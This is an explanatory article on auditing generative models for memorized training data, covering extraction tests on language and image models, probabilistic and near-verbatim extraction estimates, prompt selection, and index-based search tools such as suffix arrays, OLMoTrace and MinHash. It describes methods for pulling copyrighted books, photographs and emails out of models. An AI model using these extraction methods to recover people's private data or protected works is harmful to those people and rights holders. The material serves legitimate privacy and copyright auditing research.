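# Searching training sets for copies: auditing memorization in generative models

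## What the audit does and what a memorization rate means

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or sound after training on a large collection of examples. Most of their output doesn't closely match any of those examples, but some does, and occasionally the copying is extensive. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released for anyone to download, was given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The experimenters compared this output with the text of the novel in Books3, a collection of about 200,000 pirated e-books that formed part of Llama's training data. The two texts were in 99.2% agreement, and most of the differences were formatting or American spellings in place of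 British ones.

To audit a model for memorization, an auditor draws many outputs from it, searches the training data for identical or nearly identical items, and counts the matches. The results matter to people whose personal details or copyrighted work went into the training set. They are also relevant when a developer claims to have removed certain data from a model or never to have used it.

### How generators produce outputs

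A training set is all the data used to train a model, including the data for any fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a narrower use. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the training set well. The weights don't contain a list of files, and Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who build a model typically don't know what it retains or where. This is why auditors study outputs.

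A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" will probably get a higher probability than "moon". A selection rule then picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the rule always picks the most likely token, the output is the same every time, at least on the same hardware and settings, but it varies between runs if the rule draws tokens at random, favoring the more likely ones.

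The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

Pr(passage | prompt) = Pr(token 1 | prompt) × Pr(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of generating a passage verbatim is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the model reproduces a 50-token passage about once in 194 attempts, compared with about 60% of the time at 0.99. Ordinary prose has several sensible continuations at most points, so the chance of producing a particular 50-token passage is normally tiny. Throughout the Harry Potter output, the book's own next token had by far the highest probability.

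Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained to predict random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the prompt. Different random starts normally give different pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, and obtained a slightly grainy version of a photograph from the training set. The distance between the two pictures was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical. For comparison, re-saving a picture as a JPEG file at quality level 50 shifts it by about 0.02 on the same scale.

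### Memorization, extraction and unprompted reproduction

The field's vocabulary is unsettled. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish its terms by how a copy comes to light. They say a model has memorized a training item when a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that specific item can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user sets out to get the copy by prompting and succeeds. They use "regurgitation" for any output that copies a training item, whatever the user intended. Unprompted reproduction is regurgitation that the user did not intend, either because they asked for something else or because they gave no prompt.

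On this account, memorization happens in training, and a prompt only reveals it. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked that idea when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI. He wrote that if you measured a toothpick exactly enough and translated the digits into English, you could find a *Times* article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a "prompt" of that kind already contains everything that comes out. If a model continues an article with paragraphs that were not in the prompt, it must have got them from its training. Such a result is evidence of memorization because the same method fails on much other text.

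That seems right but incomplete, because any good model could guess some text without having memorized it. For example, a model can complete "Once upon a" with "time" without relying on any particular book. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires that the model generate the item with a probability too high for general predictability to explain. In practice, this means a higher probability than for comparable text from outside the training set.

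Learning a fact or a style falls outside the definition. Stable Diffusion can produce a perfectly recognizable Barack Obama, but the nearest training images are more than 0.3 away from the picture that Nasr and colleagues examined, so they do not count it as a copy. Text has similar cases. Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. The output wandered away from the book at once, yet it named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. The model had evidently picked up something about the novel, but the test produced no copy of its text. (Whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a "copy" in copyright law is a separate question, and courts have disagreed about it.)

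### The steps of an audit

For example, in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) audited three language models whose complete training data is public.

1. Fix the claim under test. "This model copies its training data" is too loose, because it leaves open which data and in what circumstances. Barmina and colleagues asked how much training text the models reproduce when nobody is trying to get it out, compared with when somebody is.
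2. Draw outputs. They used five kinds of prompt, ranging from nothing at all to the first 50 tokens of a training document. For each kind, and for each pairing of a model with a training set, they drew 10,000 outputs, or 200,000 in total.
3. Search the training set. The largest one held about six trillion tokens, and building a searchable index of it took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. A program then looked up every stretch of every output in the index.
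4. Decide which matches count. Some outputs that matched in full were phrases like "Thank you!", which prove nothing. The team therefore added a stricter count of outputs that share at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training set. They took that threshold from earlier work and did not calibrate it on comparable non-members, meaning items outside the training set, so its error rate in their setting is unknown.
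5. Estimate a rate and its uncertainty. Ten outputs from one prompt tend to resemble each other, and they carry less information than ten outputs from ten prompts. Where outputs shared a prompt, the team resampled whole prompts, each with all ten of its outputs. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

Each of these choices can change the result. Cooper and colleagues treat the model, the token-selection rule, the prompts, the scoring and the final decision rule as one fixed procedure, and a finding holds only for that procedure.

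### Who can do what

A developer with both the training set and the weights can carry out every step of the audit. It can search fine-tuning data that nobody outside has seen and compute the probability of a passage from the weights, instead of sampling until the passage appears. Outsiders, though, have to trust that the developer searched everything.

An outsider with open weights and an open training set can do nearly as much, and other people can repeat the work. Such models are hard to find, because most developers who publish their weights do not release their training data. With Llama 3.1, for example, researchers can test particular books that they have good reason to think the model was trained on, but they cannot search the whole training set for other text it might reproduce.

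An outsider who has neither the model nor its training set can only send prompts and read the replies. An author can compare the replies with her own books, and others can use a large snapshot of the web as a substitute for the training set. If the search finds no copies, the result is hard to interpret, because a commercial service may filter out copies that the underlying model generates.

A statistical audit can instead test whether a model was trained on a particular person's data. In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained imitation models with and without particular users' writing, then trained a classifier to distinguish between the two cases. The classifier used the rank that a model gave each of a user's actual words in its list of likely next words. With eight queries containing relatively rare words, it could determine almost perfectly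 whether a user's text had been used to train the model under audit. Those models were small by present standards, and accuracy fell when a model returned only a single word instead of a ranked list. The method supports the conclusion that a developer used someone's data, but it does not produce a copy or show that the model can reproduce the data.

### Three rates that share a name

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 outputs from a model trained on one million items. Of these outputs, 200 match something in the training set, but they match only 12 distinct items. The auditor then prompts the model with the openings of 1,000 training items, and the model reproduces 30 of the items.

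| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per output | 200 of 10,000 | 2% | How often is an output a copy? |
| Per training item | 12 of 1,000,000 | 0.0012% | How much of the training set has leaked so far? |
| Per tested item | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | How often does a deliberate attempt succeed? |

Any of the three could appear in a headline as "the memorization rate".

The per-output rate depends on the prompts, and its precision depends on how the auditor drew the sample. If the 10,000 outputs are independent, the 95% interval around 2% runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. If they come from 1,000 prompts with ten near-identical outputs each, it widens to roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. Chance also enters. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) gives a simple model of this for artificial data built from known rules. If a generator copies from the training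 set with probability λ and otherwise produces a valid item at random, the expected share of outputs that appear in the training set is

λ + (1 − λ) × P_fair,

where P_fair is the chance that a random valid item happens to be in the training set. For exact copies of photographs P_fair is practically zero. For short phrases it is not, and a model that copied nothing would still show matches.

The per-item rate grows as the auditor draws more outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a study in which a billion tokens of output from an earlier Llama model, with 65 billion weights, contained 2,934,762 distinct 50-token sequences of training text. The study's researchers estimated that further sampling would produce more than five times as many. Their headline extraction rate of 0.789% can make this amount of copying seem small.

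To measure the per-tested-item rate for text, auditors usually split a training passage into a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix, which the output has to match. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) illustrates this with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*. The rate depends heavily on which items are tested. Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 images from each, and confirmed 94 copies by their distance rule. That is about 0.03% of the pictures they tested, which they had chosen because duplication makes memorization more likely. Dividing 94 by the 175 million generated images would give a much smaller figure with no clear meaning, because the 94 are training pictures, not outputs.

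The same outputs can yield very different memorization rates. When Barmina and colleagues used the openings of training documents as prompts, between 9.0% and 13.6% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, depending on the model and training set. Between 21.1% and 35.9% of prompts produced such a match at least once in ten tries. But only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs reproduced the continuation of the document that had supplied the prompt. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so an audit that checked only that continuation would have missed them. Lemley and Cooper raise a related objection to the often-repeated estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training data. They argue that these are averages from particular procedures on particular models and do not carry over to others.

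### Why extraction gives a lower bound

Finding a copy is evidence of memorization, but a failed search is only weak evidence against it. An audit tries only some of the possible prompts and draws a limited number of outputs, and its matching rule may miss slightly altered copies. Despite its failure on *Sandman Slim*, Llama may still have memorized passages that a different prompt would bring out. Such a failure also doesn't show that a book was absent from the training set, since *Sandman Slim* was in it.

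Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between how much of a book a model has memorized and how much it is likely to reproduce. Using the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, they computed the probability of 50-token passages throughout *The Da Vinci Code*, each given the 50 tokens before it. As a baseline, they scored a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ends. Judged against that baseline, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but passages likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. A passage that only just counted as memorized would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

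The lower bound holds only if the matches are sound, because an audit that counts guessable phrases as memorization can overestimate how much the model has memorized. The bound also doesn't measure how often copies appear in ordinary use. A per-output rate is an estimate that can be too high or too low, and it applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

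## Choosing prompts and drawing outputs

The choice of prompts largely determines what an audit can find out. An auditor can give the model no prompt, the opening of the item being tested, or something in between.

| Prompt | Example for text | What the result tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the marker that opens a document | What the model produces when nothing steers it |
| Ordinary request | A request for a cover letter | How often users will meet copies |
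| Close to the training domain | A sentence from a new encyclopedia article | Whether copying increases when the subject is familiar |
| The item's own prefix or caption | The first 50 tokens of a training document | Whether someone can get the item out on purpose |

A newspaper that wants to know whether readers are getting its articles from a chatbot needs to test it with ordinary requests. A single successful attempt to extract a phone number from the training set may harm its owner, so a better test in that case is to prompt the model with the text that precedes the number in the training set. An empty prompt doesn't suit either purpose well, because few users send one, but it can produce text that nobody thought to look for.

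### Extraction from a known prefix

In the usual test, the prefix and suffix are each 50 tokens long. The model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly. The test needs only one run per passage, and many developers report its results when they release a model.

A single run can miss memorized text, though. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open language model with public training data, the start of a Wikipedia article about Yoshihiro Nikawadori, a Japanese handball player. Greedy decoding reproduced the next part of the article, except that it put him at the 1984 Summer Olympics instead of the 1988 Games, so by the usual test the model had failed to reproduce the passage.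 But randomly sampling each token from the model's 40 most likely choices had a 9.09% chance of producing the exact text.

In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measured how close greedy decoding came to reproducing a training suffix by counting the suffix tokens that the model did not rank first. They also compared the model's probabilities with a second model's, looking for tokens that the first model favored unusually strongly. This recovered some ten-token suffixes that greedy decoding had missed because one or two tokens were not ranked first.

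The token-selection rule affects how much training text can be extracted, even if the model and the prompts stay the same. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, 1,000 training prefixes. They generated 20 candidate suffixes for each prefix and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. They recovered 38.8% of the suffixes with a rule that discourages repeated words and 50.7% with a tuned combination of several rules.

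### The chance of a copy in repeated attempts

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a probability, which they compute without generating any text:

1. Feed the whole passage, prefix and suffix, through the model once.
2. At each position in the suffix, read off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the training text.
3. Adjust these probabilities for the selection rule. If the rule draws from the 40 most likely tokens, every other token gets a probability of zero, and the 40 are scaled up to sum to one.
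4. Multiply the results to get p, the probability that one attempt produces the whole suffix.

The same pass through the model also gives p for other splits between prefix and suffix, since the auditor only has to multiply a different set of token probabilities. An auditor who can see only the model's text, and not these probabilities, has to estimate p by drawing outputs and counting copies.

If one attempt produces the suffix with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one copy is therefore

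1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 0.001. Ten attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a copy, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. To reach 95%, an auditor needs log(0.05) / log(0.999), or about 2,995 attempts. Greedy decoding may never produce a copy, however often the auditor repeats it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the formula to models that fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. For these models, p is the product of each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

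The formula also shows that an auditor who draws ten outputs per prompt has a 95% chance of seeing a copy only if p is at least about 0.26, so finding none doesn't rule out a smaller p. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation against real sampling by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed.

They then applied it to 10,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, which is part of Pythia's training set. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. With random sampling and no limit on the number of attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. This is best read as an upper limit for this selection rule, since it includes emails that would take an enormous number of attempts to extract.

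Greedy decoding can also make copying look more common than it is for users. If an email counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, random sampling takes more than 17 attempts per prefix to reach the greedy rate of 1.3%. The choice of test can even reverse a comparison between two models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under random sampling for any number of attempts.

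With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, the team ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails from a collection used in spam research. With 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of these emails would have at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The two sets are not matched, however, because the emails in the spam collection differ from Enron's office mail in more than whether Pythia trained on them.

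### Estimating the chance of a near-copy

Exact matching still doesn't count an output that copies the handball player's article but gets the year wrong. An auditor may therefore want the probability that an output comes close to the training suffix, for example within five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions).

Adding up the probabilities of all such outputs is impossible in practice, because a 50-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. Estimating the total by sampling also takes a lot of compute. If the total probability is 0.001, a reliable estimate requires about 100,000 outputs for a single passage.

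Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, get a useful answer at about the cost of 20 outputs. Beam search builds several continuations side by side and keeps only the most promising:

1. Extend the prefix with each of the 40 most likely next tokens, and keep the 20 most probable results.
2. Extend each of those 20 with its own 40 most likely tokens. This gives up to 800 continuations, which the program again cuts to 20.
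3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all of the final 800.
4. Pick out the ones within five edits of the training suffix and add up their probabilities.

The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of near-copies, because the probability of each continuation in it is known exactly and the search can only leave near-copies out. The search tends to find the near-copies that add most to the total because a memorized passage consists mostly of the model's most probable token at each step. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain no more than nine of them.

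For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model with 13 billion weights had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix. The search found near-copies with a combined probability of at least 72%, including the exact one. Cooper and colleagues also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, an open model trained on them:

| Test | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
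| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles newer than the training data, the rates stayed near zero. The number of edits allowed should still depend on the content, because five edits to a passage from a novel may change only punctuation and spelling, while changing one digit of a phone number produces a different number.

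### The same models with five kinds of prompt

All of these tests start from a prefix, so they measure what someone can extract on purpose. PropMe, the method Barmina and colleagues used in their audit, compares prefixes with less targeted prompts on the same models.

The first of their three models, Comma, has 7 billion weights and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma that was trained further, two-thirds on Dynaword, a Danish collection, and the rest on Common Pile. The team checked its outputs against each collection separately. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and was trained on Dolma 3, a much larger collection made up mostly of web pages.

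The five settings were:

- no prompt, apart from the marker that starts a document;
- one very common word, such as "The";
- everyday sentences from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers;
- sentences from sources that the model had not seen but that resembled its training data, such as recent Wikipedia articles;
- the first 50 tokens of a training document.

Some of the everyday sentences were in the training data, so they would have acted as training prefixes. The team removed every sentence it found there, including 826 of the 2,000 candidates for OLMo 3. For each setting, it drew 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens with moderately random sampling. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

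| Setting | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence close to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Training prefix | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Everyday sentences led to long matches in fewer than 1% of outputs, while prefixes did so in roughly 10%. Sentences close to the training data raised the rate in every case but left it far below the prefix rate. These results are unsurprising, but in the first row, where the models received no prompt, three of the four rates are higher than the corresponding prefix rates. The exception is DFM Decoder's rate on Common Pile. Without a prompt, the model mostly writes Danish, so its outputs rarely match an English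 collection. Prompting it with a single English word raised the rate from 1.9% to 6.5%.

Most of the text in these unprompted matches is boilerplate. The team examined 100 matching outputs from each model and setting, choosing mainly the longest matches. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises or other code. Comma produced software licenses and website templates, and DFM Decoder's Danish matches were largely formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Without a prompt, the type of document depends on the model, and 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code. Licenses and templates recur in the training data with almost the same wording, so a model that starts one has few plausible ways to continue. This probably explains why the matches are so long.

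Excluding everything that looked like code cut OLMo 3's rate without a prompt from 41.4% to 8.7%, still higher than its prefix rate, which fell to 6.3%. Repetition in the training data doesn't fully explain the results either. The researchers took the first 50 tokens of each long match and counted how often they occurred in the training set. For Comma, 6.6% of unprompted outputs had a match whose opening occurred only once, compared with 5.1% of outputs from prefixes. An auditor who tested only prefixes from randomly chosen documents would have missed some rare text that the model produces unprompted.

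PropMe condenses each comparison into a propensity score:

score = rate without deliberate extraction / (rate without deliberate extraction + rate with prefixes).

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For long matches, OLMo 3 scores 0.82 with no prompt and 0.08 with everyday sentences. The score doesn't measure how much the model copies. A model with rates of 0.1% and 1% would get the same score as one with rates of 5% and 50%, so the researchers report the rates alongside it.

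They also say that PropMe is "not a compliance or audit instrument". No threshold in privacy law, copyright law or the EU's AI Act corresponds to a particular score. A low score also doesn't show whether the model can reproduce a given document, which is usually what the document's owner wants to know. The experiment covered only base models, which have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. That training could make copying more or less common.

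### Ordinary requests to chat models

Developers have dismissed some extraction results, arguing that the prompts violate their terms of use and that copying is otherwise rare. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested how rare it is in chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using 3,696 ordinary prompts for 15 tasks, including travel blog posts, tutorials and movie reviews. Because the developers had not disclosed their training data, the team searched a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web ending in March 2022.

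Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the generated text lay in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the snapshot. These figures aren't directly comparable with PropMe's much lower results for everyday sentences, because PropMe counts outputs, whereas Aerni and colleagues count characters of text. PropMe's minimum match is also much longer, at 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. Only about 2.5% of the chat models' outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

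Some of the 50-character strings were distinctive. For example, a passage GPT-4o wrote about microwaves appeared on only a handful of web pages. Others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse." To judge how much of the overlap was ordinary language, the team gathered texts that people had written for similar tasks after the models' training data ended. More than half of the human texts had no overlap, while the typical output for some models and tasks had as much as 7.5% overlap.

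Movie reviews written by people averaged more than 7% overlap with text on the web, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with the most overlap, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

Another comparison gives more direct evidence of memorization. When the team asked the models for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training cutoff as for later ones.

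Overlap varied widely by task. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap, while half of the stories written for prompts from a creative-writing forum had none. An average over all tasks therefore depends on the auditor's mix of prompts. To check whether their own mix was realistic, the researchers analyzed about 73,000 logged conversations between users and older chat models and found similar rates.

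Chat services usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the user doesn't see. When the researchers added one that discouraged copying, the average overlap for Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%. Even so, the models they tested occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. Auditors of a chat service should record these instructions if they can, because changing them can alter the result even if the model stays the same. All of these models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

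### Captions for image generators

Some image generators take no prompt. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 small models of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny pictures, and drew about a million outputs. These included copies of 1,280 different training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection.

For generators that take captions, an auditor can start by prompting with a random sample of captions from the training set. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from LAION, the collection of web pictures on which it was trained. They compared pictures by their descriptors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar pictures. About 170 outputs, or 1.9%, had a similarity score above 0.5 with some training picture, and the team saw a significant amount of copying among these. None of the outputs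 matched the picture whose caption was the prompt, so an audit that compared each output only with that picture would have found no copies. The search covered just 12 million of the more than two billion training pictures, so it probably missed other copies.

Captions from the training set may contain phrases that trigger memorized pictures, so using them as prompts can overstate how much copying users see. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used 100,000 prompts written by real users. About 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5, several of them only because the picture had a simple texture. The lower rate is consistent with training captions overstating copying, but this experiment also used a later version of Stable Diffusion, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference.

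An auditor looking for the worst case can use the captions of heavily duplicated pictures as prompts, as Nasr and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion. They flagged a caption only if at least ten of the 500 images generated from it were nearly identical. A copy that appears in fewer than about 2% of attempts would usually not be flagged.

They ran the same test on Imagen, a Google model, and found 23 memorized pictures among the 1,000 most duplicated. That is 2.3%, compared with 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is biased against Imagen because the Stable Diffusion list went much further down the ranking, to pictures with fewer duplicates. Unusual pictures gave better evidence that Imagen memorizes more. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training set, each of which occurred there only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most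 unusual.

The most targeted prompts are captions already known to trigger copying. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that popular models can reproduce a training picture after a single step of noise removal, so testing such captions takes little compute. Sometimes a phrase is enough to trigger copying. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to otherwise random prompts, about 20% of the outputs contained the same sofa from the training set.

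*Safer Prompts* (2025) used trigger captions to test whether rewording a prompt reduces copying. The experimenters ran 5,000 random captions through Stable Diffusion 2 and kept the 67 whose outputs scored above 0.85 for similarity to training images. They then generated 75 images from each caption, with and without rewording. Starting from known triggers gave them enough copies to measure a reduction. But because they chose captions that had already produced close matches, the copying rate without rewording is a poor estimate of how often other prompts produce copies.

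## Searching the training set for matches

A training set of six trillion tokens is too large to read through for every output. Even at a billion tokens a second, one pass takes 100 minutes, and separate passes for 10,000 outputs would take almost two years. Auditors therefore build an index of the training set once, then look up each output in it. The type of index limits what the search can find. An index of exact strings won't find a paraphrase, and an index that sorts recordings by their general sound may rank a copied melody below hundreds of unrelated guitar parts.

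### Exact search with a suffix array

Most exact searches of large text collections use a suffix array. In this name, a suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, not the continuation that an extraction test checks. Take a training set that consists of one sentence, "the cat saw the dog". It has five endings, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order, they are:

| Ending | Starts at word |
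|---|---|
| cat saw the dog | 2 |
| dog | 5 |
| saw the dog | 3 |
| the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| the dog | 4 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. The program doesn't need to store the endings themselves, because it can read them from the original text.

Sorting puts all endings that begin with the same words next to each other. Both endings that begin with "the" are at the bottom of the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. To look up "the dog", it starts with the ending in the middle of the list, "saw the dog". "The dog" comes later in the alphabet, so the program ignores the first three entries and searches the other two. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons.

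*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine built on this principle. Each token takes up two bytes, and its entry in the suffix array takes another five. For a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, this comes to about 10 terabytes, and a single machine with 128 processors built the index in about two days. Counting a string takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the string is. A table of every five-token string in the same collection would take 28 terabytes and wouldn't help find a 50-token match. The infini-gram index can stay on disk during a search, so the search doesn't require terabytes of memory.

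### Tracing an output to its source documents

An auditor rarely knows in advance which part of an output is a copy. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds the copied stretches and shows where they came from. It works on replies from OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published, and has five steps:

1. Find the longest matches. From each token of the reply, the tool finds the longest stretch that occurs word for word in the training set. It drops any stretch that lies inside another.
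2. Keep the least predictable. It multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. A reply of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, keeps 23 stretches.
3. Retrieve documents. For each stretch, the tool fetches up to ten training documents that contain it, chosen at random if there are more.
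4. Merge. It joins overlapping stretches and combines snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the reply.

In the first step, the tool needs only one search per starting position to find the longest match, so a 458-token reply takes 458 searches, even though it contains more than 100,000 different stretches. Suppose a model trained on the toy sentence writes "the cat saw the cow". That text isn't in the training set, but the search still finds where it would go in the alphabetical list, just before "the cat saw the dog". The ending that shares the most opening words with it must be directly above or below that place. Here the one below shares four words, so the longest match is "the cat saw the". The tool can search from all positions at the same time. On 98 real conversations, it took 4.46 seconds per reply on average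 to find the matches and fetch documents from a training set of 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace is meant for curious users, and some of its rules don't suit an audit. A match can't continue past a period, so a copied paragraph shows up as several separate sentences, perhaps all shorter than 50 tokens. Merging can cause the opposite error. If one document contains "to be or not" and another contains "or not at all", the tool may highlight "to be or not at all", which neither document contains. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of the output.

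The full OLMoTrace code isn't public, so Barmina and colleagues wrote their own version, SimpleTrace, for the PropMe experiments. SimpleTrace lets a match continue past the end of a sentence and merges two matches only if the combined text occurs in the training set. It also looks up each output as a whole.

Most of the storage and computation goes into the index. The index for Dolma 3, the training set of OLMo 3, is 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to build, or about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors. Searching takes much less computation. Tracing 64 passages of up to 256 tokens took 7.4 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for the team's reconstruction of OLMoTrace.

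To check accuracy, the team took 90 documents from its three training sets and made four queries from each: the document itself, up to 1,000 tokens, and 128-token passages from its start, middle and end. SimpleTrace found the source document for 357 of the 360 queries. In the other three cases, the text occurred in more than ten documents, and every document the tool returned contained it. All the queries were unaltered pieces of training text, so the test doesn't measure how well SimpleTrace finds a copy that contains a mistake.

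### Near-duplicates

Exact search can miss copies with small changes. If a model copies 60 tokens but replaces one in the middle, the longest exact match is about 30 tokens, and an audit that requires 50 misses the copy. A different style of quotation mark or an extra line break can have the same effect. A word's position may also matter, because some tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a text than after a space. To remove prompts that occurred in the training data, Barmina and colleagues searched for both encodings of the first word. SimpleTrace also looks for whole-output matches after standardizing spaces and variant characters.

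Copied computer code is hard to find because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name splits an exact match in two, and the remaining fragments, such as the opening of a loop, occur in many programs. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on seven-token snippets because they rarely contained a renamed item. Beyond 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. The rival method reduces each snippet to a set of short fingerprints and measures how much two sets overlap, so one changed name only partly reduces the overlap.

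The usual tool for finding near-duplicate documents, MinHash, also compares sets. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used it to find repeated documents within training sets. They treated each document as the set of all its five-token sequences and defined the similarity of two documents as

s = sequences in both documents / sequences in either document.

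This ratio is the Jaccard index. Computing it for every pair in a large collection would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it from short signatures:

1. A hash function turns every five-token sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence.
2. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s.
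3. It repeats this with other hash functions until each document has a list of 9,000 numbers.
4. It divides the list into 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group.

All 20 numbers in a group agree with probability s²⁰, so the chance that a pair becomes a candidate is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance that a pair is selected for detailed comparison is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. The program therefore compares only a small share of all pairs in detail, but it misses some near-duplicates.

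Lee and colleagues checked each candidate pair by edit distance, the number of token edits needed to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer text, subtracted the result from one, and counted the pair as duplicates if the answer was above 0.8. Skipping such a check lets in some false matches, though perhaps not many. *Zyda* (2024), which documents a training set of 1.3 trillion tokens, estimates from a sample of 4.8 million pairs that no more than 3.1% of its MinHash matches were wrong, judged by edit distance, at a similarity threshold of 0.4.

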